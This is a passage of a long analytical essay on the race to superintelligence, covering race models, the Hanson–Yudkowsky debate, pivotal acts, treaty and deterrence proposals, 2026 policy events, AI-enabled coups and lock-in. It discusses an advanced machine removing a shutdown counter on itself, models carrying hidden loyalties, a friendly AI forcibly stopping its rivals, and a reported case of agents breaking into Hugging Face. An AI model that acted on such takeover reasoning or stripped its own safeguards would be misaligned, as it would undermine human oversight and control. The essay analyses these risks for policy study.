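Knowledge raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by being reckless, and even a team that knows it is strong must worry about a close rival. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.3, and it prefers even a 30 per cent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions.

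More knowledge does not always increase the risk. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when the teams know neither capability, 78 per cent when each knows only its own, and 67 per cent when each knows both.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and no knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the same increase in teams lowers the risk from 3 to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. The real number of teams may be large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

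There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is very different from running a company with billions of dollars at stake, but a company that falls behind presumably faces stronger pressure.

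The finding about knowledge is less secure, because the teams in the model cannot make a deal. When rivals try to slow down together, secrecy helps whoever wants to cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose newest systems stay hidden for a while. The longer the systems stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more it is tempted to break the agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

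Racing also affects how much anyone knows about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and AI systems away from it. The model omits this effect. Its teams can always achieve complete safety by going slower, whereas a real team might be willing to slow down and still not know how to make its AI safe.

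The model's most hopeful result is that, with two teams, no knowledge and *µ* at 1, reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely. A machine that served everyone's extrapolated wishes would give the losers much less reason to mind losing, which is one of the strongest arguments for Yudkowsky's proposal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a more ordinary promise, by firms, to give away much of any enormous profit. Both promises would reduce enmity only if rivals believed them, and a government might not believe that a foreign laboratory was building a machine for the good of all humanity.

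### How much a lead is worth

Suppose the friendly AI comes first and a rival follows the same path some time behind. If capability doubles every *d* months and the lead is *L* months, the leader is

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as capable as the follower. A three-month lead is worth a factor of only 1.19 if capability doubles every year. If it doubles every week, the same lead is worth a factor of about 8,000.

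The doubling time could shorten if AI took over AI research. For example, if machines did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go five times as fast. The table starts from a doubling time of one year.

| Share of research done by machines | Speed of research | Doubling time | Worth of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1 year | 1.19 |
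| 80% | 5× | 10 weeks | 2.4 |
| 95% | 20× | 18 days | 32 |
| 98% | about 50× | 1 week | about 8,000 |

Most of the effect of automating research comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. A laboratory could automate nearly all its programming and still have only a modest lead if its researchers had to wait for experiments to finish or new chips to arrive.

Being 8,000 times as capable also doesn't make an AI 8,000 times as powerful. Even a far cleverer opponent can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. But in some contests a much smaller advantage is enough to win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within three years he and his local allies had conquered the Aztec Empire. Whether a lead is decisive depends on both its size and how much the rival can do to stop the leader.

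### The dispute about speed

The best-known argument about whether one project could pull so far ahead took place between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sound of a machine suddenly becoming superintelligent.

Yudkowsky thought that a small team could make a few discoveries about how minds work and build a machine that could then outgrow the rest of the world. His main example was evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and built on much the same plan, but people have been to the Moon. He inferred that a modest improvement in a mind's design could have enormous effects.

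Hanson thought that intelligence depends on many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which no single team could produce alone. Teams would buy, copy and steal each other's best ideas. He pointed out that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, yet neither had let one village or factory take over the world. He expected AI to speed up growth again, with many participants sharing the gains.

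Yudkowsky and Hanson both later found support for their views in AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. The program learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple design could overtake centuries of human knowledge very quickly. Hanson replied that success at one game with fixed rules showed little about how many tools a general intelligence would need.

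Language models have not settled the argument either. They need huge amounts of human writing and data centres costing billions of dollars, which is closer to Hanson's view than to the idea of a small team succeeding through a clever insight. But Yudkowsky's view better fits the fact that they learned law, programming and chemistry by a single general method.

So far, leads have been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year passed before another company had a model that was clearly as good. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken each other repeatedly. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone could download were on average only about three months behind the best models overall. Companies may have longer leads in private, since they test models before releasing them. But with a doubling time of a year, a six-month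 lead would be a factor of only 1.41, which would hardly be enough to take over the world.

This is good evidence against a decisive lead at the present pace, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did almost all the research. The same three-month lead could then be a much larger advantage, unless the follower stole a copy of the leader's model in the meantime.

### Stopping the rivals

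In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to get control of matter quickly. He thought that if it could solve the protein folding problem, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, it could order custom DNA from a laboratory and use it to make tiny machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem in 2020, which sped up biological research but did not lead to tiny machines. Designing a working machine out of proteins is much harder than predicting the shape of an existing protein. A superintelligence might manage it, but this history is a reason to doubt confident claims about which problem is the last obstacle.

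Even if a friendly AI had the means to stop its rivals, it would still have to find every one that mattered. If there were 72 secret projects and it had a 99 per cent chance of finding each, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of finding them all. It could improve these odds by watching the most advanced chips instead of the researchers, because very few factories can make them. It could also keep looking, since a project it missed this year would be dangerous only if that project could catch up.

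Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that prevents everyone else from building an unfriendly AI. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He gives it to show roughly how drastic the act would have to be, not as a recommendation.

A threat of this kind might itself cause a catastrophe. Governments with nuclear weapons would have no way to check that a foreign machine about to become unstoppable was friendly, and they might attack before it was ready. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions proposals in which the United States and China would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's project. In that situation, the leader would be in most danger just before its lead became decisive. Andrew Critch, who described the automated production web, argued in 2022 that a laboratory planning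 a pivotal act would make other laboratories less willing to trust it, and so make the race worse.

A friendly AI might do better by being patient. It could cure diseases, share the profits and offer to defend anyone who gave up their own project. But if a reckless rival were three months behind, it might have to choose between acting by force and letting the rival finish.

### Keeping its goals

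A machine with good goals would normally want to keep them, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, but it might not be able to. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short profile, says that one foundation for a friendly AI would be a theory of how an agent can rewrite its own code and still have stable preferences. Without such a theory, each rewrite carries a small risk of damaging the machine's goals. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 per rewrite, the chance of damage over 50,000 rewrites is about 39 per cent.

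Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* suggests a simple safeguard. Suppose a young machine usually makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day. A counter would stop it from seeking more once it had made 50,000 that the programmers had not checked, and would shut it down at 51,000. The counter would have to run after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour. But a more advanced machine might notice the counter and remove it as a fault in the code, so that machine would have to understand why it should slow down, and agree to do so.

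The stability that preserves good goals would also preserve bad ones. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a machine that would look for its programmers' mistakes, and he made coherent extrapolated volition replaceable. But a machine that misunderstood what counts as a mistake would also misjudge the corrections.

Land would say that these precautions doom the machine, because a mind that stops to consult its programmers, or holds back when people might object, will lose to one that does neither. How long a friendly AI can stay ahead depends on the size of its lead, such as a three-month head start over a rival, and on how much its precautions slow it down.

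| Share of growth rate the friendly AI gives up | Time until the rival catches up, from the rival's start |
|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly 25 years |
| 10% | 27 months |
| 50% | 3 months |

If the friendly AI wins within that time, it can stop the rival from growing, and Land's argument no longer applies. The friendly AI could then be as slow and scrupulous as it liked.

Land's objection is therefore about the race, and it is a strong one there. If safeguards halve a machine's growth rate, a short lead will not be enough, and its makers will want to remove the safeguards just when they matter most. If safeguards reduce the growth rate by only 1%, almost any lead will be enough. Nobody knows how much safeguards would slow growth, and the amount may differ for each one.

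### Why Yudkowsky now wants a halt

In 2001, Yudkowsky was impatient with people who wanted to stop a technology altogether. He wrote that society never goes backwards and that any solution must be a way to move forward. In 2010, the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, still doubted that anyone could enforce a global treaty restricting AI, because its benefits and competitive advantages were so great. The institute put its effort into friendly AI instead.

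Yudkowsky has since reversed this advice. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the same institute, since renamed, argue that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They still think that one with the right goals could do immense good, but they no longer hope that anyone will build it in time.

Their main reason is how companies now make AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a machine's goals and understanding how they worked. Today's developers train a network with billions of adjustable numbers until it behaves well, and they cannot read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something rather than crafting it. A careful definition of coherent extrapolated volition is little use if nobody can put it into the machine. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had already written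 that coherent extrapolated volition was far too complicated for a first attempt.

They also think there would be no second attempt, because nobody could correct a mistake in a machine that can overpower everybody. Safeguards that worked on weaker machines may fail on one this powerful.

If they are right, winning the race would do little good. If even the most careful team had only a 5 per cent chance of building a safe AI, its victory would almost certainly end in disaster, and finishing three months ahead of a reckless team would hardly improve the outcome. It would make more sense for every team to stop until somebody knew how to build AI more safely.

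Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, disagreed with much of this in 2022. He accepted that researchers might get no second chance with the first machine able to take over, but he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then, and that weaker AI systems could help with the research. The case for a halt depends mainly on whether safety can improve gradually along with capability. If it can, a cautious leader may still be worth having, though it would need a large enough lead to be cautious. If the improvements stop working when the machine becomes powerful, a cautious leader would only delay the disaster a little.

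A halt would have to apply to the cautious leader as well as the reckless follower, and no friendly AI would exist to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a halt jointly, partly by monitoring large collections of AI chips.

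## Stopping the runaway by agreement among people

Until somebody knows how to build a friendly AI, a halt to development would depend on people keeping to it themselves. Each side would have to trust its rivals, check on them, or deter them from continuing. How much trust, checking or deterrence they would need depends on what one side could gain by continuing while the others stopped.

### Two versions of the race

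Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take more risks and neither gets far ahead. If only one races, the country that holds back gets 0, and in the first version of the game the country that races gets 4. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
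|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing: A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would fail for the same reason as the fish farmers' pact.

In the second version, racing alone pays only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its machine.

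| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now hold back if B does, but it should still race if B races. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/2. Each country must therefore be fairly confident that the other will hold back, but neither would gain by cheating.

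Which version is closer to the real race depends partly on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if the winner controls its machine and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is then below 3 if the chance of losing control is above 25 per cent, and 2 if the chance is 50 per cent. But both governments would have to believe the risk was that high. If B were confident of controlling the machine, B would race, and A would do better to race too, even if it feared losing control.

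In the first version, racing is always better by 1, whatever a country believes, but a country will still hold back if it expects to lose more than 1 in penalties by racing. The penalty has to be above 2 if inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, and above 10 if they would catch only one cheat in ten.

Verification can work even without a penalty, because it gives the other side time to respond. Suppose inspectors discover two out of three secret projects, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that both get 1. Cheating then yields 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2, the same as for racing alone in the second version. This works only if inspectors discover the project before the cheat has a decisive lead, so they need to watch something slow and visible, such as the construction of data centres.

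None of this requires a singleton, which would also control taxes and territory. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty bans members from trading in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations has now done so. Superintelligence would be a harder case. Industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and a country that broke the treaty could only make some money, whereas a country that broke an agreement on superintelligence might be able to take over the world.

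### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether narrow rules like this one could protect civilisation from every technology it might invent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

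Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

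He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people gain by each doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees |
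| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people would miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The polluted lake is a small example of type 2b. The race to superintelligence is closer to type 2a, as another of Bostrom's examples shows. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

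Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks that ending all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing people's motives would rarely be enough, because for some type 1 technologies even one destructive person is too many. That leaves policing and global governance. He imagines policing individuals by having everyone wear a camera and microphone, with AI looking for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Stopping states would require an institution that could make them comply even when their security was at stake.

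Such an institution could have less power than a singleton, since Bostrom says it would not need to make states cooperate on most other issues. But he adds that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough for his hypothesis. Such a superpower would bring the world much closer to a singleton.

Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue against waiting until a black ball appears before building any of this. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. They could have greatly reduced the danger, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by getting rid of most of their weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited cuts. International agreements also take years, and the warning might come only days before the danger.

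Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a technology that one person could use to kill billions, such as a germ. The correction is fair, but the limit matters less than it seems, because Bostrom thinks the surveillance might have to be in place before anyone knew the technology existed.

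Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses a similar idea, "recipes for ruin". He notes that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what else people have developed. For example, a deadly germ does little harm to a population that is already immune. Inventing defences first could therefore make some technologies much safer, though Nielsen accepts that others may be so hard to defend against that the only option is not to develop them. He also argues that an obedient superintelligence could be as dangerous as a rebellious one if it obeyed somebody like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. A halt that ended once machines were obedient would leave this danger in place.

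For now, training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive chips, so a rule would only have to cover some companies and governments. If a home computer were enough, the danger would become type 1, and enforcing a halt would require monitoring nearly everyone.

### A treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, has a plan to prevent this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover everyone.

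The proposed agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could house more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored building. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

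Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. They admit restricting research is normally a bad idea, but past progress has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, the 16 chips anyone could keep at home would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. The table shows how long they would take to train an equally capable model if methods kept improving at this rate.

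| Years of further progress in methods | Time needed by 16 chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months |
| 3 | 27 days |
| 5 | 3 days |

After a few years, the limit on chips would no longer protect anyone. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If a country broke the rules, other governments would first impose sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

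The main objection is that governments do not want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede this, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Enforcement is also weakest against the United States and China, where it matters most. A coalition could punish a small country, but no higher authority could punish either of these two. If one caught the other cheating, it could resume the race or attack. In the first version of the game, the threat to resume the race might be enough to deter cheating if inspectors could detect it quickly.

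### A threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but do not rely on the treaty. They argue that if one state seems about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and think it already describes the leading states' position.

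In the first version of the game, the threat of sabotage would lower the payoff for racing alone. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, the expected payoff falls below 3 once sabotage works more than a quarter of the time. Neither country has to trust the other under this scheme, and it allows much more development than the treaty would. States could build AI for their armies and economies, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, as long as they did not appear to be trying to dominate everyone else.

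But nobody knows where that line is. Companies release slightly better models every few months, and no single release may seem worth a war, even if together they lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on how they would escalate, and they list choosing the thresholds as one of the problems with no purely technical solution.

The most serious criticism, from *Against racing to AGI*, is that the scheme relies on the threat of military escalation. Hacking a data centre might not start a war, but if companies learned to protect their projects from sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack. A leader might then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it become unstoppable. The treaty has a similar last resort, but its inspections would give governments more time and better information before they reached it.

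### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave these ideas a partial test.

| Step | Did it depend on rivals? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised safety policy, February | Yes | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | No | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, September | No | Only Anthropic |
| White House accord, September | Six companies signed together | Nobody |
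| US–China dialogue on AI, September | Yes | Nobody |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November | Yes | Nobody so far |
| American rule on chips in foreign data centres, November | No | The American government |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense in either version of the game, since a company that holds back while others race gets 0. But if every company adopted this policy and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

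OpenAI paused training without waiting for its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

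The games suggest that nobody should hold back, but they treat holding back as a single, permanent choice. At the present pace, a short pause would leave a company only slightly behind. A two-week pause would put it behind by a factor of 1.03 if capability doubles every year, but by a factor of 4 if capability doubled every week. Companies may therefore be least willing to pause when development is fastest, which is probably when a pause would matter most.

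In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also could not compel anyone to slow down.

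On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. It could still help if the second version of the game is the right one, because companies would then mainly need evidence that their rivals are being careful, and an honest auditor could provide some.

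The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

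Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the two countries' dialogue on AI and that they expected to share methods for testing models before release, as HeadTopics reported in *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

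The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced it on television the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding also would not affect the race to superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that competition did not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

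Some signs suggest that beliefs are moving towards the second version of the game. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a machine a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Meta is still in the race, and the American government still wants to win it.

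### Whether capital escapes political control

Land would not expect any of these agreements to last. He regards capital as a process that gets around any attempt to direct it. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he also argues that acceleration leaves people less and less time to think. By the time governments had agreed on a rule, the technology would have moved on.

The trade in AI chips offers some support for this. The United States restricted sales of its best chips to China, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November, the US government announced a rule against this. It now requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump has also suggested that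 Nvidia could sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the government is investigating an executive for possible chip smuggling, and that Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company with ties to the executive.

Smuggling and rented computers show that control is imperfect, but they do not prove it impossible. A smuggler may move some chips in a suitcase, but a large data centre needs a lot of electricity and takes months or years to build, so it is harder to hide. Officials can also watch the few factories that make the best chips. The November rule may have loopholes, but companies in five countries now need permission for purchases that did not require it before.

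China's behaviour also fits Land's view poorly. The best chip Chinese companies can legally buy from Nvidia is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own supply. He is not a neutral source, but if he is right, companies are giving up better computers for a national goal, which would not happen in a process that simply followed the highest return.

Governments can direct capital, but the United States and China are currently directing it towards winning the race. American export rules slow China down, but they also give it a reason to develop chips that American officials can't control. Land may therefore be right that the race will continue, but for the wrong reason. The main obstacle to stopping it is rivalry between states, and states, unlike capital, can sign and enforce an agreement. The licences and shipping records that the United States now uses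 to stay ahead could help both countries check that neither was secretly racing.

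## Weighing unchecked competition against an authority nobody can correct

An agreement between rivals can collapse as soon as one of them expects to gain by leaving. A singleton would avoid this problem because nobody could leave, but there would be no way to stop it if it turned out badly. Anyone who favours a singleton therefore has to show that this danger is smaller than the danger of competition. In this section, an outcome is good to the extent that people would want it on reflection.

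### What nobody could put right

Bostrom expects a singleton to form eventually, but he also gives reasons to fear one. People living under a bad singleton could not escape it or compare it with a rival. By contrast, when one country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and its reformers can point to places that do better. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed could watch West German television.

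Bostrom also warns that a singleton would make all of civilisation depend on one authority. Some invented figures show how this differs from the previous objection, which sounds similar. Suppose a good government has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a tyranny in any century.

| Chance that a tyranny ends in any century | Share of time under tyranny in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
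| 1% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the first row, a world of 100 independent states would have about 17 tyrannies at any time, and a singleton would be a tyranny about 17 per cent of the time, so the average person would be no worse off under a singleton. The other rows assume that tyrannies last longer when they have no rivals. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing the means of correction. The exception is a failure that kills everybody, because no other societies would be left to start again.

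The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (highlights published by Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and most Chinese people could return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. So to last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it. Caplan thinks free neighbours make such successors hard to find, because the regime has to let its future leaders see how foreigners live in order to keep up, and what they see may demoralise them.

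Caplan regards any movement towards world government as the main political danger because such a government would have no neighbouring states to keep up with. He sees anything that helps with succession as the main technological danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which summarises Caplan's chapter, mentions surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders. A superintelligent ruler would be an extreme case, since it might never need a successor. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

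*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, argues that such a regime is unlikely to arise because it would have to take several difficult steps, including dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. A commenter on Econlib also argued that would-be despots often need a foreign enemy to justify taking extra powers, and a world government would have none. This argument has some merit, but a despot can find enemies at home, and a world government could treat every separatist as an enemy.

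Democracy might not be much protection either. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that voters already know too little about what their governments do, and that a world government would make this worse. A person whose vote is one of several billion has little reason to study the government's policies. Today, people who cannot outvote a bad policy can sometimes move away from it, but they could not move away from a policy that applied worldwide.

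### Seizing power with machines

The likely harm from a singleton depends partly on who creates it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Plotters have always needed helpers, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because their troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

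Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, each with a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, there is a 12 per cent chance that all twenty will go along. If twenty copies of one AI model replace them, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the plot has a 90 per cent chance of getting all the help it needs. Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, but they can surprise each other in a way that copies of a program would not.

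Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with machines loyal only to them. Somebody could secretly train a loyalty into a model before an army or a government adopts it, and that model might pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

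These remedies show that obedience can be dangerous. A model that does whatever its owner says is safer in one way than a model with goals of its own, but it would also help its owner commit crimes. A model that refuses illegal orders would be better, though it would sometimes have to decide what is illegal. If a president declared an emergency and told an automated army to arrest the judges who had ruled against him, the model would have to decide whether the order was constitutional.

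The plan for a friendly AI has the same problem. A machine that took control of the world on behalf of humanity would look like a coup to everyone outside the laboratory. They could not easily check whether its makers had meant what they said, because a group that wanted to help everyone would take most of the same steps as a group that only claimed to.

### Lock-in

Even a tyranny with machine soldiers might eventually soften, as many human ones have, rather than lead to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct them. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blog post by someone who thinks AI may cause lock-in, concedes that the case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". That case rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), with Lukas Finnveden and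 Carl Shulman.

Their argument has three steps. First, an institution could record its founders' values in great detail, and keep the record accurate by storing many copies and correcting any that changed. Second, it could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to apply those values to situations the founders never imagined. Third, if the leading powers also gave the institution the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. No human institution has managed the second step. The philosopher William MacAskill compares it to Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the Constitution means.

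The argument shows that lock-in may be possible, but not that anybody will choose it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists several ways it might happen besides institutions run by AGI, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal people, and the ability to redesign oneself or create new kinds of being. He is not very confident that these things will happen. Some of them would not need a singleton, because a thousand immortal rival rulers, each with a star that nobody could attack, could keep things the same for as long as one ruler could.

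A singleton could also make good values permanent, and few people would object to a ban on slavery that nobody could repeal. But people who are right about one thing are often wrong about another. John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) was one of the most liberal works of its time, yet Locke did not think a state should tolerate atheists. A singleton that had locked in his principles would have been better than most governments of 1689 but worse than many of today's.

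### A simple comparison
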